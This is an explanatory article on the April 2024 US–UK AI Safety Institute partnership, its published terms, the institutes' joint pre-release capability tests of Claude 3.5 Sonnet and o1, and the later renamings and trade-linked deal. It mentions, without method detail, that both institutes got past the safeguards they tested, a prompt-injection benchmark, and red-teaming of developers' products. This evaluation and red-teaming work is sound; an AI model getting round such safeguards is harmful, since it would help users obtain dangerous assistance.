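# The US–UK AI Safety Institute partnership of April 2024

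## What the two governments agreed in April 2024

On 1 April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding in Washington, agreeing that their countries' AI safety institutes would work together on testing advanced AI models and share what they learned. The partners were the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The partnership took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

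The agreement concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A pre-deployment test evaluates such a model before its developer releases it to the public. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

In April 2024, the US and UK governments signed a new memorandum with a list of things to do. Five months earlier, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had already listed two agreed partnerships, one with US AISI and one with the government of Singapore. Ars Technica (2024), carrying a Financial Times report on the signing, described the deal as the world's first bilateral arrangement on AI safety, but the earlier partnerships mean that this description needs some qualification.

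### Two institutes from one summit

Both institutes date from the days around the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ian Hogarth, who chaired UK AISI, wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at the summit, and that 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. On the summit's last day, 2 November, Rishi Sunak's government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team formed about six months earlier, into UK AISI. Raimondo welcomed the launch and promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

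US AISI was still hiring its leaders when the two governments signed the memorandum, and Ars Technica described it at the time as "yet to begin its work". An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) traced the institute's legal origin to the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed at the end of October 2023, but it had no director until 7 February 2024. UK AISI, by contrast, had already tested a frontier model before the model was released.

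UK AISI was part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), while US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave UK AISI the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its tasks were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Its early evaluations would cover misuse (in cybercrime or biology, for example), harms to society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system. US AISI's tasks overlapped with these but put more emphasis on guidance. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *NIST Debuts the Initial Steps to Tackle the Challenges of AI* (2024) listed them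 as developing guidelines, evaluating models and pursuing research under Biden's order.

DSIT argued that a state institute was needed because developers tested their own products to no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold. But DSIT kept the institute's powers narrow. UK AISI is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe. Like its American partner, it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. DSIT acknowledged that the institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems, and the leading companies had pledged that access voluntarily.

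The two partners differed more in funding than in purpose. DSIT cited an initial £100 million for the taskforce and promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level each year to the end of the decade if the need persisted. The £100 million does not correspond exactly to the institute's budget, because DSIT kept some of the taskforce's other work. The only available launch-year figure for the US institute comes from a vendor's blog post, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, which puts its budget at $10 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025.

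The funding gap has persisted. DSIT budgeted £66 million for UK AISI in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029–30. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI has about $15 million in fiscal 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It also estimates that even a minimal version of the center's assigned tasks would cost $26 million a year. In a June 2026 budget presentation, NIST (2026) proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. That would exceed the think tank's minimum but still be well under half of the British budget.

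When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed a single AI researcher. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records 23 new researchers by February 2024, and Hogarth counted more than 30 technical researchers in May. In an October 2026 speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred". The Commerce Department's announcements from early 2024 name US AISI's leaders, but no comparable headcount is public.

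When the agreement was signed, Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of US AISI and Elham Tabassi was its chief technology officer. Kelly had been an economic policy adviser in the White House and had helped draft the executive order. Paul Christiano, probably the best-known researcher among the institute's early leaders, had not yet been announced. Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety later in April, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The job was to design and run tests of frontier models, above all for capabilities that matter to national security. Christiano had earlier led work at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback.

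On the British side, Hogarth was chair, and the research leaders included Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, from the University of Oxford. DSIT's founding paper left the post of chief executive open. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT in July 2026 and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. By November 2026, UK AISI's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

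### The published terms

The public knows the memorandum through a short UK government note, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The note was published the day after the signing and summarises the memorandum's "key elements". The overall aim is an "interoperable programme of work", which in practice means each institute should be able to use the other's methods and results. The note then lists five activities.

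The institutes intend to agree on a common way of evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and procedures behind the tests. Otherwise, two teams can measure the same ability and get different answers because they set different tasks, run them on different software or allow the model a different number of attempts. In April 2024 UK AISI open-sourced Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which could serve as part of this common infrastructure. Hogarth presented the release as a partial answer to the problem of coordinating across borders, but did not describe it as a product of the memorandum.

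They also intend to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is the only term that sets a number, and it is easy to meet. A public model can be studied without special permission from its developer, and UK AISI ran a round of such tests by itself that same month, covering cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. The published terms do not mention joint pre-deployment tests, which are harder, although the institutes carried out two before the end of 2024.

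The provision on technical research is broad. Its stated purposes are to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models and to bring the two countries' policies on AI safety and security closer together. The summary includes no project, budget or deadline.

On staff, the institutes intend only to "explore personnel exchanges". An institute could satisfy that wording by discussing exchanges and deciding against them.

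Finally, they intend to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts may be the most important of these limits, because the institutes study models that belong to private companies and obtain them under agreements with those companies. If a developer gives one institute access on condition that it not share the model or the findings, nothing in the published terms overrides that condition. The Financial Times reported that the partnership was modelled on the relationship between GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the US National Security Agency. The comparison is a useful guide to how closely the two governments wanted to work, but it describes the movement of information less well, since intelligence agencies largely exchange material they have collected themselves.

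UK AISI's notice of the deal, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, went further than the summary. The institute wrote that the two sides would "share model access and enable expert talent transfers", but the summary doesn't mention model access and its term on staff is weaker. Two weeks later, Donelan's written statement to Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), repeated the five activities almost word for word and left out model access. A ministerial statement to Parliament is the more careful document, so it seems safer to read "share model access" as a hope, or as loose drafting, than as an agreed term.

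The published summary uses the verb "intend" for all five activities. Governments commonly use this wording to record a political commitment without creating a legal duty. The summary contains no timetable, dispute procedure or penalty for inaction. If one institute stopped sharing results, the other could complain and its ministers could raise the matter with their counterparts, but the published terms would give them no basis for legal action. The non-binding form let the two governments sign quickly, start at once and change the work as the technology changed, but it also left either government free to end the cooperation.

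Neither government appears to have released the full text. The UK government's web page for the memorandum has only the summary and shows no update since 2 April 2024. Withholding the text was a choice rather than a general rule, since in January 2024 the UK government published the numbered clauses of its memorandum with Canada, *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024). Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether the US–UK agreement has provisions on confidentiality, duration, withdrawal or model access.

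### The first reactions

The two signatories presented the deal as urgent. Donelan told the Financial Times that the next generation of models "could be complete game-changers" and that the coming year was the time to act. Britain also had a practical reason to want an American partner, since most of the leading developers were in the United States. Donelan argued that the US government's expertise was essential to understand the risks and to hold companies to their promises. Raimondo expected the joint work to produce better evaluations and more rigorous guidance.

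A European Commission spokesperson told Science|Business (2024), a news service on research policy, that the EU welcomed cooperation among democracies. The spokesperson said the Commission would set out its own cooperation with US AISI at a trade and technology meeting in Leuven later that week.

The same article carried the clearest criticism by a named person, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of Iris.ai, which makes a research tool for scientists. She warned that leaving out some parties with a stake in AI "raises the risk of fragmented approaches taking hold across major regions". She was concerned that two countries would settle on methods that others had no part in making. Neither government is on record as replying directly. The closest thing to an answer is the memorandum's clause on working with other countries and the Commission's plan for a parallel link to US AISI. These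 reduce the risk of separate camps, though a set of bilateral deals does not by itself produce a common method.

GZERO Media's *The US, UK forge truce on AI* observed that both countries lagged behind the European Union on comprehensive AI legislation and had relied on lighter measures. Donelan had told the Financial Times that Britain did not plan to regulate broadly in the near term because the technology was changing too fast. Her argument has some force for detailed technical rules, which can go out of date within months, but it is less persuasive for rules on access. A government can require companies to let a public body examine a model before release without knowing what the model will be able to do. Without such a requirement, the institutes' joint programme depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models they were testing.

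### Staff exchanges and the San Francisco office

The Commerce Department put "expert personnel exchanges" in the subheading of its press release, and the Financial Times reported that researchers from both countries would go on secondment. Hogarth's report of May 2024 covers the memorandum and the plans for work with the United States but does not mention any secondments between the two institutes. There is no public evidence that exchanges took place, and no published account names anyone who moved under the memorandum or gives a number. Exchanges may have taken place without publicity, particularly where the work touched on national security.

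On 20 May 2024 Donelan announced that UK AISI would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer. According to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*, a research director would lead the first team of technical staff there, and the office's aims included closer collaboration with the United States and joint evaluations of models. Hogarth wrote that the office would let UK AISI work "hand in glove with the US" and recruit on both sides of the Atlantic.

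The office was a British initiative, and the memorandum's published terms do not provide for it. Its location suggests that the companies were at least as important a reason for opening it as the partner institute, since several leading developers are based in San Francisco, while NIST has its headquarters in Maryland. It is unclear whether the office opened on schedule, because the institute's list of posts includes the announcement but no post about an opening.

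### Agreements with other countries

The memorandum's final clause commits the two governments to developing "similar collaborations with other countries" and to working with other governments on international standards for AI safety testing. Britain has since reached at least three further bilateral agreements in this field. The published accounts of those agreements do not name the US–UK memorandum as a model.

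Canada came first, on 20 May 2024. The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, published by Canada's innovation and science ministry (ISED), is firmer on staff exchanges and computing than the terms agreed with the US. The two countries "will put measures in place" for professional exchanges and secondments, and UK AISI will share its priority access to British public supercomputers for joint research. The statement also includes a planned research programme with US AISI on "systemic AI safety", the protection of the social systems in which people use AI. It is still a statement of intent, and it left a full memorandum on AI safety for later.

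The UK's agreement with Australia came two years later. Narayan and the Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton were due to sign it in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Like the American agreement, it is a memorandum that was made public as an outline. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries "aim to" share information on AI capabilities and risks, exchange best practice in testing and conduct joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the deal will "open the door to staff exchanges", wording about as cautious as that of 2024. Australia's institute was still being set up, so UK AISI was again the more established partner.

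Germany's institute was newer still. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the German National Security Council decided to create it on 8 June 2026. The joint statement with Britain followed on 30 June. The statement, which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduced in *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, provides for sharing best practice in evaluation, aligning research priorities and exchanging knowledge and expertise between teams. In it, Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, noted that the cooperation reflects Germany's membership of the EU and the powers that EU law gives to the European AI Office, a limit that the other agreements did not need.

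In the American memorandum, the two governments promised to test a model together. The published terms with Canada, Australia and Germany cover sharing methods and expertise, but do not commit the partners to examining a particular system together.

The multilateral part of the clause developed into a network of institutes. In May 2024, Hogarth described such a network as a way to divide the work of testing and spare companies from dealing with each country separately. Governments endorsed the idea at the AI summit in Seoul that month, in a statement of intent to support safety institutes and the links between them. The group was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

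Britain's coordinating work is most visible in the network's publications. UK AISI posted accounts of the members' discussions in February 2026, ahead of the AI summit in India, and again in July, after a meeting in Seoul. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, had promised that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the July meeting. Kendall also named France, Germany and Canada as partners in a field that the United States and China dominate. UK AISI's July post covers best practice and open questions about how to measure AI systems. This guidance is a step towards the international testing standards that the two governments set as a goal in 2024, but it is still some way short of a standard.

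## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release

In the autumn of 2024, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested two unreleased models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This went further than the memorandum, which promised a joint test on a public model. Newer models have since overtaken both models, so their scores are now mainly useful as a historical record of what the two governments could measure and how precisely.

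### How the institutes got access

US AISI secured its access through two agreements announced on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out that the agreements are not legally binding. Either company could therefore stop handing over models without breaking the law.

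UK AISI was not a party to these agreements. NIST mentioned it only once in describing the plans, saying that US AISI would work closely with it when giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In the announcement, NIST did not promise UK AISI access to any model.

The British institute already had its own access to unreleased models. Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* disclosed that UK AISI had tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with US AISI under a memorandum of understanding, which Anthropic credited to the partnership announced that April. This appears to be the earliest public record of the two institutes sharing test results. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure a rare move and reported that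 UK AISI was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind until then.

It is unclear how deep that early access went. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that it was probably as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would otherwise have said so. Anthropic had said that its techniques for getting answers the model would normally refuse to give were internal. If UK AISI lacked such techniques, its testers could have missed some of the model's abilities because the model refused to answer. But this argument relies on what Anthropic did not say, and the company may have left the details out.

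By November 2024, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, some of them already public. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models.

### How the Sonnet test worked

The institutes published their results for the upgraded Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released it. The tests covered four areas: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. In their technical report, the institutes describe a "limited period of access" but don't give the number of days.

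Staff at each institute began with a development set, a small group of practice tasks separate from the main test. They checked the results by hand for faults in the setup that might make the model seem weaker than it was, and adjusted the prompts and software to fix them. Then they ran the full set of tests, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up the results. They shared initial findings with Anthropic before the release.

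Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, which means that it worked through a task in steps and used software tools along the way. Each step has the same structure:

1. The testing software sends the model a prompt with the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, such as a command to run.
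3. The software executes that action inside a sealed virtual computer.
4. The software adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again.

The loop ends when the model completes the task or reaches a limit. In the American cyber tests, the limit was 100 messages per attempt. Cutting it to 50 would have lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point, so a higher limit would probably not have helped much.

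The cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text, the flag, so success is easy to check automatically. Both institutes gave the model ten attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure, called Pass@10, suits situations where a user can tell at once whether an attempt worked and can try again if it didn't.

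To judge how much the new model added, the institutes compared it with models already on the market. These were the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. To avoid underestimating the new model, the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, but this could have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

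### Inspect, the shared software

The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* described Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, as a way for a wide range of groups to develop their own tests. A shared framework also helps make the two institutes' work interoperable, as the memorandum intended, because each institute can run the other's tests without rewriting them.

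For the Sonnet test, US AISI converted two public benchmarks to the Inspect framework: Cybench, a collection of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model. Outside the joint tests, US AISI modified an ETH Zurich benchmark for studying attacks that hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The modified version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, includes a bridge that lets the benchmark run in Inspect.

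US AISI's use of Inspect is the most concrete sign that the two institutes were using compatible methods. But there is no public evidence that the memorandum led US AISI to choose it. The software was free to everyone, and Ilott and Leung reported that other governments and some leading developers were using it too.

### What the Sonnet test found

The main scores were close to those of the best reference model in most of the tests.

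| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks (Cybench) | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US AISI | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% |

Cybench has 40 tasks, so the two models' scores of 32.5% and 35% differ by one task, 13 solved against 14. The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary with a different set of similar tasks. When each task is either solved or not, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share solved and N is the number of tasks. With p = 0.325 and N = 40, that is about 0.07, or 7 percentage points, while the gap between the two models was 2.5 points. The comparison is somewhat firmer than this calculation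 suggests because all the models attempted the same tasks, but a difference of one task is still far too small to rank them.

The British result has the same problem. An "apprentice" on UK AISI's scale has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity, and the suite had only 14 tasks at that level. The upgraded Sonnet solved five and the best reference model solved four. The standard error at that level is about 13 percentage points. The new model was therefore behind by one task on the American cyber test and ahead by one task on the British test.

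Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge in the original competition, which makes the models' absolute performance easier to interpret. The models did best on tasks that people had solved within minutes, and none of them solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes. The upgraded Sonnet failed to complete any of three harder tasks, even when UK AISI's experts gave it hints or corrected it partway through.

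On the model-improvement test, 0% means no improvement on the starting model and 100% usually means matching the best human entry. Despite the lead of 57% to 48%, US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the June Sonnet, and the test used only nine tasks. The 48% figure is slightly uncertain, because the detailed results give the June Sonnet 46% and show no reference model above it.

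The widest gap was in general reasoning, where the British tasks included looking up information, interpreting data and working out whether a business activity was profitable. UK AISI warned that its staff had not run some of these tasks the intended number of times, and that some failures counted against a model may have been technical faults. The institute believed it had fixed most of these problems.

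For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research, which its makers had also given to human experts. Without software tools, the upgraded Sonnet scored well below the experts in every category tested except reading data from tables. US AISI then gave it a Python environment with standard biology packages, since the experts had been free to use tools on the relevant questions. With these, the model slightly outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but the tools made no clear difference to its answers on molecular cloning. The improvement on sequence questions was probably the most useful finding about method in the exercise, because a test without tools would have missed an ability that ordinary users could easily have drawn on.

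In the fourth area, both institutes were able to get round the safeguards they tested.

### The o1 test in December

The institutes published their second joint evaluation on 18 December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released o1. They had again shared initial findings with OpenAI before the release. The evaluation covered cyber attacks, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The upgraded Sonnet was now one of the reference models. NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describes o1 as largely comparable to these models, apart from additional abilities in cryptography challenges.

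| Test | Institute | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks (Cybench) | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

o1 has two entries because the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46% in its summary of the cyber findings and 36% in the detailed results. NIST used the lower figure.

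The Cybench result is the strongest evidence of a real advance in either test. OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks, against 14 for the best reference model. It solved every task that any reference model had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. It was thus ahead of each top-scoring reference model on four tasks and behind on none. If o1 and one of those models were equally good and differed on four tasks, o1 would be ahead on all four by chance about one time in sixteen. A real advantage is therefore likely but not certain.

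The institutes received a version of o1 that differed slightly from the public release. It lacked some of the planned protections, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their agents to help it recover from errors and ran the full tests. Some problems remained, so they fixed what they could and ran all the tests again. The procedure for Sonnet had not included a second full run.

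These faults probably lowered some of the scores. In one group of British tasks, which require the model to work with external tools that may contain bugs, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, against 72% for the upgraded Sonnet. OpenAI (2024) stated in its system card, the safety document published with the model, that the final version of o1 followed formatting and other instructions better than a near-final one, but it did not specify which version the institutes had tested. The released model may therefore have been more capable than the government scores suggest, and UK AISI said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

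US AISI also consulted more outside experts. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the cyber tests and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

In the biology test, US AISI checked whether the multiple-choice format was inflating the models' scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Scores generally fell for o1 and most of the reference models. The fall suggests that part of the earlier performance came from eliminating unlikely options. Strict marking also contributed, since some of the wrong answers were very close, such as 380 where the correct length was 379.

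The December report also shows how stable the scores were, because US AISI retested the upgraded Sonnet as a reference model. Its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%, or one task, and its model-improvement score fell from 57% to 49%. The institute had changed the setup, allowing ten attempts per task instead of five and more messages per attempt, and was now testing the released version. Even so, the eight-point drop is almost as large as the model's nine-point lead over its best rival in the first report. Such scores are hard to compare unless the same team produced them in the same round of testing.

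### What "joint" meant in practice

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as "separate but complementary tests". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks and describes the testing as parallel. "Parallel" seems a fair description, because each institute ran its own tests and reported its own scores, although they tested the same model before release, used the same basic agent loop, discussed methods and interpretation, and published under both names.

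Dividing the work let the institutes run a wider range of tests in a short time than either could have alone. US AISI relied mostly on public benchmarks, which outsiders can repeat. UK AISI contributed 32 private cyber tasks, which were less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

The institutes did not check each other's capability results. Neither report includes a capability test that both institutes ran on the same tasks, so readers cannot tell whether the two teams would have reached the same score. The memorandum's common approach to evaluation was supposed to solve this problem, among others.

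Biology was the least joint part of the published work, because only the US institute released its findings. Both reports state that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and neither gives a reason. The most likely one is that the findings were sensitive, since Ilott and Leung had explained that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. The two institutes may well have compared their biology findings in private.

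Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the institutes had conducted "several joint testing exercises" since April. The institutes may therefore have run more joint tests that year than the two published reports cover.

### Criticism and the limits of the tests

The sharpest criticism came from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the Sonnet results showed dangerous capabilities combined with weak protections. The group wrote that in any other industry, a key product that failed safety tests would be recalled and its successors delayed. It called on Congress to formally authorise US AISI and empower it to continue its work.

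The institutes had claimed much less. In both technical reports, they warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether a model "is safe or appropriate for release". The tests had no pass mark, so Sonnet could not have failed them. The group also read too much into the biology comparison. US AISI had tested practical research skills, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. It recommended laboratory studies with human participants to find out whether a model's help makes a practical difference.

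But the disclaimer does not address the group's main point, which was about what happens after a worrying result. Neither institute could delay a release, and neither report records whether the developer changed anything in response to the findings. The 2024 scores were so imprecise that a release ban based on them alone would have been hard to defend, but requiring companies to explain publicly how they had responded would have been easier to justify.

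According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but repeatedly objected that the British and American institutes did not use standardised methods. The two 2024 reports support that objection. UK AISI graded its cyber tasks by the professional skill they required, while US AISI used competition tasks with recorded human solving times, so a developer could not directly compare a UK AISI score of 36% with a US AISI score of 32.5%.

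## Joint work after both institutes were renamed

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, the legal origin of US AISI, as one of his first acts after returning to office in January 2025. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. By then both signatories of the memorandum had left government. Howard Lutnick succeeded Raimondo at the Commerce Department, and Peter Kyle had held Donelan's old post since Labour won the British election of July 2024.

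The new administration also talked about AI differently. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Vice President JD Vance told the February AI summit in Paris that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Within four months, both governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

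### The British change in February

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on problems such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

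The institute continued to research how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks. The government ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", which is true of its main tests but not of the whole programme.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change more fully in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He said work on bias would continue elsewhere in the department, for example through a programme that supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".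 That instruction covers Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

The AI Security Institute probably still focused on AI escaping human control, although Meyer thought it no longer appeared to. Kyle's letter warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", and in the spring of 2025 the institute published research on whether models could copy themselves and on how to control AI agents. Meyer also thought the institute had dropped societal risks. Its work on bias was the clearest loss, but some societal research continued, including a September 2025 study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters.

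Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, regretted that loss. He told Meyer that AI systems can amplify social and political biases, and that a narrower institute could leave a range of harms unaddressed. Kyle's letter addresses this concern only in part, because funding remedies for bias is different from testing the most advanced models for it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, cautiously welcomed the change. She was glad that the renamed institute might examine military uses of frontier models, but warned against superficial checks that would clear systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government's press release announcing the new name had also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which gave her some grounds for concern. Ian Hogarth,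 still the institute's chair, defended the change by arguing that the institute had focused on security "from the start". This fits its early tests for weapons and cyber attacks, but its original plans also included harms to society.

### The American change in June

US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI on 3 June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept CAISI inside NIST, along with most of its technical work. It would still write guidelines, reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. Lutnick asked it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

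Most of the additions concern other countries. CAISI was to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including possible hidden backdoors, and to track the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international AI standards. Britain regulates American technology companies, so these last two duties could put CAISI at odds with its closest partner. The statement does not mention UK AISI.

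Lutnick did not announce the end of any particular programme. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), Kelly had emphasised watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, and reducing the risks of models. Neither watermarking nor loss of control over AI appears among the new duties.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the announcement. He saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and thought lawmakers still had to give the centre enough money and authority. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

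Carson was largely right about the testing, which continued, and Carvao was largely right about its intended purposes. The testing mattered more for the partnership with Britain. After June, both institutes had official instructions to focus on cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, so they still had plenty to work on together.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The two governments included the partnership in a new agreement on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. The Technology Prosperity Deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and one of its AI items concerns the institutes. In the full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the governments state that they intend to advance the partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They list work on best practice in measurement and standards, a better understanding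 of the most advanced models, and "exchanging talent between the Institutes".

The wording on staff is firmer than in 2024, when the governments promised only to explore exchanges, but the wording on tests is weaker because the item doesn't promise a joint test or the sharing of results. The White House wrote in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, though "refocuses" seems the better description.

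The deal creates no legal obligations, commits no money and leaves existing agreements as they were, so it did not replace the memorandum of April 2024. Unlike the published 2024 terms, it takes effect alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement the two countries reached in May 2025. This condition made the deal's item on measuring AI models depend on negotiations over tariffs and food rules.

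Within three months, the United States used that condition to suspend the deal. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that officials confirmed the suspension on 15 December. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before the deal could resume. British rules on food and industrial goods frustrated American officials, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). The British government replied that it looked forward to resuming work as quickly as possible.

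The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival as still partial by late October, with Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules unresolved. There is no sign that the suspension stopped the institutes' technical work, and they published a joint evaluation in July 2026.

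### Testing the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic

Six days before the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published an account of how the two institutes were testing their products. This work was red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find. The 2024 tests had mostly measured what a model could do.

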